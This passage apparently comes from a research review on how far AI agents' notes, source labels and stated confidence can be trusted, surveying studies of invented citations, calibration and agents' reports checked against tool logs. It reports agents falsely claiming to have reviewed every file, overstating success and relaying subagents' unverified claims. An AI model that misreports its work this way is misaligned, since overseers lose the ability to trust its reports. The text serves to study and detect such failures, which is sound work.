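A language model writes a claim and its source label in the same way, by producing text that is plausible given what came before. If the maintenance agent never opened the config file, its context contains nothing to keep it accurate about the key or about how it learned of the key. It could write "The config file still holds the old key (observed)", which reads naturally even though both the claim and the label would be wrong.

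Asking a model for a source may prompt it to invent one. Naser gave the models the same topics without requesting references and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses, although the software used stricter rules for recognising citations in this test and may have missed informal ones. An agent faces a similar request every time it saves a note in a tool with a compulsory source field. If the field has no "unknown" option, a model with no source has to make one up or choose a label that doesn't fit.

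Errors within a citation also tend to occur together. Rao and Callison-Burch found many entries in which the authors, title and venue were all wrong, because the model had described a different paper. But they also found entries with only one wrong field, and the made-up co-authors in Topaz and colleagues' study were attached to real papers with the right journal and year.

None of this shows that models mislabel false notes more often than true ones. They might even mislabel true notes more often. A model might write "observed" on the inferences it is most confident in, and if its confidence tracks accuracy, those would be true more often than its other inferences. Most of the mislabelled notes would then do little harm. The important question is whether the model has some usable sign that a claim or a source is invented.

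### Questioning a model about its own references

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, looked for such a sign by questioning models again. They picked 200 computer science topics and asked each of six models for five reference titles per topic. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact title returned no results. Four experts labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By the Bing test, GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60% and GPT-3 74%.

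The researchers then asked the same model about each title directly and indirectly. For the direct test, they asked ten times whether the paper exists and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect test, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the paper, so that the model couldn't copy its earlier answer. They then had the model rate how much the lists of names overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, in which witnesses who really saw something should agree on details that nobody suggested to them. A model should give roughly the same authors each time for a paper it saw in training, but it would have to make up new ones for an invented paper.

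Both approaches worked well for GPT-4. On the discrimination measure, where 0.5 is chance, the question about authors scored 0.88 and the best direct question scored 0.89. The author question worked better than the direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds of question worked best for every model. Neither approach was effective for GPT-3 or the smaller Llama 2 models.

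GPT-4 wrote the invented titles as fluently as the real ones, yet its answers to later questions could be used to tell them apart fairly well. This is evidence that the failure that produces an invented title doesn't completely prevent the model from detecting it later. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that part of the problem lies in how models generate text rather than in what they have learned. However, the test only shows that questioning can recover the information afterwards, not that GPT-4 had it in usable form while writing the title, and GPT-4 clearly didn't act on it.

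The method can miss invented titles. GPT-4 made up the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named the authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Its answers were consistent because the invented title and the wrong authors came from the same real book. The method also flags real papers if the model remembers the title but not the authors.

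### Later evidence for a usable signal

Nobody seems to have repeated the author question exactly on models from 2025 or 2026, but several later experiments are relevant. Naser ran each request three times. Of the citations that a model gave in only one run, 29% were real, compared with 89% of those that it gave in at least two. Xu and colleagues also found that models repeated real references far more often than invented ones. Agreement between models was an even more reliable sign that a reference was real. Naser could confirm 17% of the titles that only one model gave and 96% of those that three or more gave.

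Asking models to judge whether a reference is accurate has worked less well. Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, from published papers. The models were right 38% of the time on average, although guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the items were misleading or that unusable answers counted as mistakes. The references also came from other people's papers, whereas Agrawal and colleagues asked models about references the models had generated themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model to check a bibliography just by reading it.

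A few models now decline to answer when they lack a reliable reference. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 52% of Topaz and colleagues' trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 15%, while the other 24 models almost never did. As a result, Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10% of all responses. But when it did answer, it invented the reference 21% of the time, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered nearly every time. Opus 4.8 may have declined the hardest cases or just been more cautious overall, and we can't tell which without its answers to the questions it declined.

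Researchers can also look for signals of false citations in a model's activations. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write 108,000 references and trained simple classifiers on the activations of one of them, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. For each field of a reference, such as the authors or the year, a classifier separated correct entries from wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.81 to 0.92. The score fell to about chance when they applied a classifier trained on one field to a different field. If this also holds for notes, a signal that detects a false fact might not help detect a false source label.

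Some of that signal may come from the wording of the references rather than from an inner record of having made them up. Chen and colleagues took the activations while the model read the finished reference back, so the activations could reflect features of the text. In Naser's data, invented references had fewer authors and rarely contained "et al.", and a classifier that saw only such features scored 0.88. The two studies used different models and references, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a convincing test for an inner signal would have to rule out these surface clues.

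On balance, the evidence suggests that models have a partial signal of when they are inventing something, but seldom use it. Software can often detect this signal by repeating a request or asking for a detail, then comparing the answers. False facts and false labels are therefore unlikely to always occur together, at least for the more capable models. Nobody has measured how often they do, because the citation studies don't score the truth of a claim and the honesty of its source together.

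### What carries over to an agent's notes

A model that writes a reference from memory has no tool call to check it against. An agent's notes are most like this when they state something the agent learned in training, such as a library's default setting, and give a source for it. The audits of models without search suggest that these sources may also be fabricated, although the exact rates in the audits depend on the topic and on how the researchers phrased the request.

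When an agent writes a note about a tool call, such as "the restart succeeded at 14:02", the output is usually still in its context, so it can copy the time instead of recalling it. The studies with search are therefore the better guide here. They suggest that agents will seldom invent a source outright, and will more often get details wrong or cite sources that don't support the claim. The comparison is loose, though, because an agent that searches the web handles many similar pages, while a maintenance agent may have only one restart to report.

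Repeated questioning, the most successful self-check for references, can't be used the same way for such a note. It works for references because a fresh session of the model has the same training, and so the same memory of a famous paper. But a fresh session has no memory of this morning's restart. Given only the note, it would either repeat the time written there or guess, and neither answer would be evidence of when the restart happened.

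The harness has a log of tool calls that the model lacks, so a program can reject a note that cites a nonexistent call, much as Rao and colleagues' tool flagged dead links. The program can also copy the time and file name from the log so the model can't alter them. The log's timestamps can reveal late citations, which are hidden in the finished text. For example, they can show that the agent opened the documentation page only after it had written down the number of retries. Even if the agent opened the page first, the claim still needs to be checked against what the page says.

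## How far a model's stated confidence can be trusted

The tool log shows whether a call took place, but not how likely a note is to be true. The simplest way to estimate that is for the agent to write a number such as "90%" beside the claim. The number's reliability depends on how the model produces it.

### Four ways to get a confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the most direct measure of its confidence is the probability it gave to its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, software can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Confidence in a sentence is harder to measure because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same claim. A low probability for "the restart succeeded" may only mean that the model could also have written "the restart worked". Reasoning also distorts the measure. *Confidence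 Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has already written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning will give "C" a high probability in its final answer. The same problem arises when an agent reasons before writing a note.

Software can also give the model a finished answer, prompt it to judge whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the word "true". Researchers call this method P(True). It measures the model's confidence in the claim rather than in the wording, but it requires a second call to the model and access to token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

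Repeated sampling works without that access. The software sends the model the same question several times and counts how many answers agree. This multiplies the computation needed, and a model that has firmly learned something false will give the same wrong answer every time.

Finally, the software can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Only this method lets the model write its confidence into a note by itself. The other methods need a harness to collect the probabilities or repeat the question, then add the result to the note.

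Asking a model to state its confidence is the easiest method, and it can work better than harder ones. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these methods except P(True) on research tasks in which agents searched the web. Confidence stated at the end of a task separated right answers from wrong ones with an average discrimination score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. It beat four measures based on token probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It also beat agreement across eight runs in four of the six combinations tested.

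*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found the reverse for trivia questions on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Stated confidence scored 0.55, while a measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens scored 0.70. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but this seems to come from counting how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires an answer key, whereas an agent can only count how many answers agree.

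*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and found that models could predict fairly well which questions they would get right. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that training can make a model's stated probabilities follow its accuracy. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was still too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

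Later work suggests that the advantage of stated numbers is less general. Michael and colleagues found that stated numbers had only a slight advantage for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured calibration errors of 0.11 to 0.42 for the token probabilities of six chat models and 0.41 to 0.71 for their stated percentages. However, they asked about each answer option separately, so a model's percentages for one question did not have to add up to 100%. They also compared chat models with the same models before chat training and found that the training raised accuracy but added 0.13 to the calibration error of the token probabilities. The chat format added another 0.03.

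### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models gave an answer and a percentage, which the researchers scored with the Brier score.

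Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini was the most accurate, with 82.7% of answers right, but the paper ranks Opus first on calibration and concludes that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, because the two scores are equal to three decimal places. A volunteer who answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each, is a better example. The volunteer got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, so they must have been better than Gemini at judging which of their answers to doubt.

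Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. That doesn't by itself prove that a model is badly calibrated. The model in the earlier example that wrote "60%" on every note was perfectly calibrated and still scored 0.24. The guesser scores better only because it is so predictably wrong. However, no perfectly calibrated model can be expected to score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show serious miscalibration. Its stated confidence was mostly either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

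The questions about unknowable facts most resemble the maintenance agent's claim about a config file it never opened. On these, the models mostly stated 25% confidence, which was if anything too cautious, since they guessed right more often than that. So current models can recognise that they are guessing, at least when a question makes it obvious, but an agent that takes the old key for granted may never notice that it is guessing.

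In a preregistered study that appeared in May 2026, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence in their preferred answer averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

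The researchers varied only the difficulty of the task. They asked the models to predict how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how likely that prediction was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the real probabilities from official life tables. On average, the models stated 34% for the 1-year margin, when the real figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92%. People are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, and part of the explanation is statistical. If confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does.

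So a harness can't fix a model's confidence labels by subtracting nine points from each. Labels on easy claims, which are already too low, would drop further, and labels on hard claims, where a reader most needs the warning, would still be too high.

Reasoning models did much better at predicting lifespans. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Their answers were also more precise, though 61% were still multiples of five, compared with 91% for the others. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and about 0.12 with more. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore be better calibrated than these averages suggest, but neither study included them.

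### Rating its own answers

A note is the model's own writing, and models seem to report higher confidence in an answer if it appears to be theirs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolated this effect by presenting the same question and answer in two ways. In one, the user asked the question, the model's turn contained the answer "C", and the user then asked for a confidence rating. In the other, the user's message contained the question and the answer "C", followed by the request for a rating.

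The researchers supplied the answer in both versions and tested all four options for every question, so the model often rated an answer it would never have given. "Own" here means only that the answer appeared in the model's turn. The comparison excludes any benefit a model gets from working out the answer itself, so it can show the effect of position alone.

On average, the six open models stated confidence percentages that were 18 points higher when the answer appeared in their own turn. The difference was equivalent to 27 points when they chose from phrases and 16 points with P(True). The difference varied a lot between models. For percentages, it was 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and less than 2 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases. The effect also appeared in arithmetic problems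 and in questions without answer options.

Only one of four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence ratings for them would add up to 100%. When the user supplied the answers, the models' ratings added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the answers appeared in the model's turn, the totals were between 198% and 315%.

Part of the difference for percentages may come from the wording, because the researchers asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. As a remedy, they propose presenting the model's answer as if it came from the user and then asking for a rating. This reduced the calibration error, but three of every four options they tested were wrong, so almost anything that lowered the ratings would have reduced the error. They don't report whether the change also made right answers easier to tell from wrong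 ones.

When an agent writes a claim and a confidence label together, it is rating a claim in its own turn, where confidence ratings are highest. After compaction, the harness may return the note in a user message or a tool's output, where the agent might rate the same claim lower. But the agent reads the old rating in the note, and nothing prompts it to make a new one.

### How a model arrives at the number

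*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), by Kumaran and colleagues, gives evidence that a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering, not only when someone asks for a rating. This happens even when the model has no sign that it will be asked. The model stores the representation at a position just after the answer and retrieves it later. The representation explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities don't, so it seems to reflect how well the answer fits the question and not just how probable the wording was.

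Compaction probably erases this stored estimate, along with the trace of an answer's source that Afendulev and colleagues found. If so, the model would have to form a new estimate from the summary.

A stored estimate can be poor, or the model can fail to use the best information it has. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the second failure in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first had a model answer questions without mentioning confidence. They then trained a linear predictor on the model's activations to estimate how often it would get each question right in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rates. Next, they asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem, and trained another predictor to estimate the percentage it would state.

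Each predictor corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence was below 0.04 in every layer. So although the model's activations contained good information about its chances of being right, the confidence it stated seemed to be based on something else. The similarity may have been low partly because the two predictors came from different prompts. When the researchers used another method to compare the directions within the confidence prompt alone, the similarity was 0.26.

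When Miao and Ungar asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", a slightly misleading name. They asked for the rating first and recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so only the instruction to solve the problem can have caused the change.

This may not carry over to agents. Evidence from larger models doesn't clearly favor rating a note in a separate call over writing the claim and its label together. Li and colleagues tried both with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and in both cases discrimination was weak early in a task and rose sharply at the end.

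### Training and steering

The Brier score offers one way to train a model to state better numbers. Suppose a claim has a probability p of being true and the model states c. Its expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The stated number doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only if c equals p. So the model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and several training methods now subtract a penalty of this kind from the reward for a correct answer.

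*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) shows why reinforcement learning calibrates stated confidence less well than theory predicts. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model that almost never states 30% gets almost no feedback on whether 30% would have been better. Before such training, the three small reasoning models in the study stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it.

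They then trained Qwen3-8B with a Brier penalty. Its calibration error fell, but its stated confidence still clustered at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on the harder of two maths benchmarks than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. Michael and colleagues found a similar insensitivity to difficulty.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, for example, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target still matches the 60% that were right. The researchers train on equal numbers of answers at each target value, but have the model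 imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

This extra stage lowered the calibration error after training with the Brier penalty from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths problems, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on questions outside maths, which the training didn't include. Discrimination on the questions outside maths rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. A larger model than the 8-billion-parameter one tested might do better. The claims in an agent's notes are unlikely to resemble the questions in its confidence training, so the results outside maths are more relevant.

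Cacioli's experiment on the small Gemma 3 failed at first for a related reason. The preregistered plan was to have the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then train it to state a confidence that matched its success rate. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions where its most common answer was right, which removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The trained model still stated near-maximum confidence almost every time. Its discrimination fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and its accuracy dropped by almost eight percentage points.

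Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which wasn't in the registered plan. Discrimination on new trivia questions rose to 0.77, but the model now stated 5% or 95% on nearly every question. It was right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%. The labels would help someone decide which notes to recheck, but taking "95%" literally would be a serious mistake. Accuracy again fell by more than seven points. On questions from a different benchmark, discrimination was only 0.62.

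Miao and Ungar adjusted models' stated confidence by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. They used their accuracy predictor to estimate how likely the model was to get a question right, then pushed the activations along the confidence direction until the model's stated confidence roughly matched that estimate. On maths problems, this reduced the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

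These are large gains, but the researchers averaged 50 ratings for each question. The method also needs access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers. It estimates the model's chance of solving a question, not whether a particular answer is right. A harness that has the predictor's estimate could write it into the note directly, without steering the model to state it.

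### Agents that estimate their own success

Most of these experiments use short questions with known answers. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks closer to an agent's work. Three models attempted 100 programming tasks that typically involved changes to several files. Separate instances of the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success before it began, at three points during it and after it finished. They could read the code but not run the tests.

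| Model | Before | A quarter of the way through | Three quarters through | After | After searching for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Seeing the finished work didn't improve the models' estimates. Discrimination was 0.53 to 0.64 before the task and 0.51 to 0.58, close to chance, after it. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be noise, but they point the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's confidence. In one case, an estimator gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would need an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. Another estimator gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

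The estimates fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models were becoming aware of trouble, and low confidence halfway through a task was no better a guide to the outcome than high confidence.

Asking the estimator to search for bugs before giving a number reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT's estimates fell uniformly, which a simple correction could also have achieved. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, although this difference could be due to chance. Even with the search for bugs, all three models did worse than someone who knew the overall success rates and gave the same estimate for every task. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, compared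 with 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the constant estimates.

The researchers also tested whether models prefer their own work, using 25 of the tasks. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both may have preferred GPT's patches for their quality, since those patches had a higher success rate over the full 100 tasks. This doesn't contradict the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, because that bias depended on whose turn the answer appeared in.

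Li and colleagues had the agent state its own confidence at every step as it worked, which is closer still to writing notes. They tested five open models with up to a trillion parameters on hard research questions that took between 13 and 32 steps on average. Halfway through, the agents' stated confidence averaged 77%, but 31% of those runs ended with a right answer. Discrimination at that point was no better than 0.60. If a harness had stopped every run with stated confidence below 90% at the halfway point, 64% of the stopped runs would have been failures, compared with 62% of all runs.

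By the last step, discrimination had risen to 0.85, although the agents still stated 65% confidence on average and the calibration error was 0.34. The researchers' explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, and a confidence rating for the old line gives little information about the new one. On the hardest web-search benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one switch. Confidence began to follow correctness only after the last switch. But the last switch tends to come late, so the same pattern would appear if confidence ratings simply became more accurate as the agent approached an answer.

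Results differed on programming tasks. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, three of the models had discrimination scores between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues think this is because earlier changes to files persist, so agents switch direction less often. Their final scores are also much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues. The models and tasks differ, but another likely reason is that these agents had run commands and seen the results, while the separate estimators had not. If so, an agent's confidence in a piece of work is more reliable after the agent has tested it than after the agent has only reread it.

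Agents write many of their notes in the middle of a task, such as just before compaction, when a forecast of the final result is least reliable. But a note usually makes a smaller claim than "this task will succeed", and an agent may accurately judge whether a restart succeeded without knowing whether the service will stay up. None of these studies scored confidence in individual notes, so it is uncertain how much of the overconfidence carries over to them.

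### What a bare "90%" leaves out

Suppose the maintenance agent's note reads "errors fell because of the restart (90%)". The number could refer to the drop in errors, its cause, or both. Two readings show the drop, so 90% would be low for that part, but it may be far too high for the cause. If the number follows a paragraph with three independent claims, and the agent is 90% sure of each, the chance that all three are true is about 73%.

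The same ambiguity may explain some of the poor forecasts by research agents. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, an agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. It stated confidence of 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% over four searches, changing its approach twice. It then stated 85% when it opened the right person's page and 95% at the end. The early numbers may have been reasonable ratings of the current search, but they were not forecasts of the final answer. A reader who saw only "55%" in a note could easily mistake it for one.

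A confidence figure alone also doesn't show what evidence the model considered. For example, two notes might each give 90% confidence that the restart fixed the service. If both rely on the same pair of readings, the second note adds no evidence, but a later agent could mistake it for independent confirmation. And if that agent finds a traffic chart, it can't tell whether the model had already accounted for a drop in traffic when it wrote 90%.

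A stated confidence can also become outdated. "The config file still holds the old key (90%)" may be a fair estimate on Monday but a bad one by Friday, after the operators' weekly change of keys. The note's date may not be enough to show how old the estimate is, because the agent could have written the note on Thursday from a file it read on Monday.

A more useful label would read "90% sure at 14:10 that the error count was lower than at 14:02, from two readings of the monitoring tool", with a separate and probably lower number for the cause of the drop. Someone could then check the claim against the actual error counts at those two times. After checking a few hundred notes, they would know how often this agent is right when it says "90%".

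## Agents' accounts of their own work, checked against the log

When a coding agent ends a review with "I read every file", it puts a source label on the whole review. A reader will then take its findings as observations and assume that where it reports no problem, it looked and found none. The tool log shows whether it opened the files.

Studies that compare agents' reports on their own work with logs are the closest thing to a direct test of the source labels on notes. Agents write most of these reports for users, not for themselves. But as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent that resumes a task in a new session also depends on records of earlier work. Agents also usually write both reports and notes while many of their tool calls are still in the context window, so they could look up what they did.

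### Claims to have read unopened files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' accounts of their own work with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), check an infrastructure configuration (100 files), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files) and plan a software team's work from its backlog (519 files). The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. They didn't break any tools or put the agents under pressure, and their prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

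Running out of context can't explain much of what followed. The security audit totals about 17,000 tokens, and even the proofs, the largest set, would take up 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Those models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

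The coverage rule was lenient, counting a file as touched if any tool, even a keyword search, showed the agent a single line found in no other file. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Agents admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6%.

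Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 others. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366 of the first group, more than half of their complete-review claims overall were false, which is a reason for caution about trusting such claims on similar tasks.

| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete: false claim | Incomplete: silent | Incomplete: admitted |
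|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
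| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Every model was misleading about its coverage in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 nearly always commented on its coverage, truthfully or not, while Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. If they labeled notes the same way, Opus 5 would usually fail by giving a wrong source label and Grok-4.6 by giving none. A missing label does less harm because it doesn't give a later reader a reason to skip checking the note.

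Smyth and colleagues describe several runs that they picked because they were clear-cut, so they aren't typical. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read a billing service's full source after opening 41 of 100 files, and it missed all four defects. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Opus 5, in one of its better reports, stated that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called most of the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

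The log showed which files an agent had touched, but a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the wording of a report amounted to a false claim, an omission or an admission. It judged each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Its verdicts mostly varied between false claim and omission, so the total number of misleading reports varied less than the split between the two. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because a model can make the same mistake all eight times.

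The coverage rule misses some overclaims. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, but its review still counted as complete.

### Missed defects and delegated reading

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The false claim didn't cause the misses, but it removed the reader's reason to look again.

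Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. Still, someone who reads "I covered 74 of 240" knows that 166 proofs need checking, a warning they wouldn't get from "I covered all 240."

Many harnesses let an agent delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each return a short account of their work. This might help with long reviews, because each subagent has less to read. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs on six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. They counted a file as touched if any of the agents had read from it.

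| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The researchers conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. The last row supports this, since agents that delegated and still missed something were less likely to admit it. But a user who receives a report doesn't know whether the review was complete, so their chance of being misled depends on all the runs. Across the 600 runs in each condition, delegation reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

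When a main agent delegates work, it may see only the subagent's account and not the tool calls. If the subagent then skips a file and claims otherwise, the main agent can pass on a false claim that it had no direct way to check. In a note, the right label for a finding taken from a subagent's account is "reported", not "observed". Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

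### Real work with overstated results

OverclaimBench measures one kind of claim on tasks that its designers built. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary development work instead, using conversations that programmers had agreed to log while working on public code. They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then conceded or corrected it. By comparing each claim with the records, they sorted 339 claims into four kinds. (Some claims belong to more than one.)

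| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after pushing the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when there were ten |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | A cause of silent audio, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", from a check of an older version |

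Only 13 of these 339 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. More often, the agent had really edited the code or run the tests, but then claimed a result that this work didn't establish. In one case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The log would show that the test ran and passed, but "the plugin starts normally" was an inference, and saving it as an observation would be the most dangerous labelling error.

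An agent added four items to a six-item to-do list and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The same wrong total was in its notes file on the state of the project, where a later session could have relied on it. The agent corrected the count only because the user asked how the total had jumped.

These percentages describe errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded, so they may not match the mix of errors that nobody noticed. To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) and three or more in 57. They also built a detector, FaithDetector, which gives a report and the preceding log to GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the four kinds of error. On 2,356 claims from the sample, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.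 When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These rates imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

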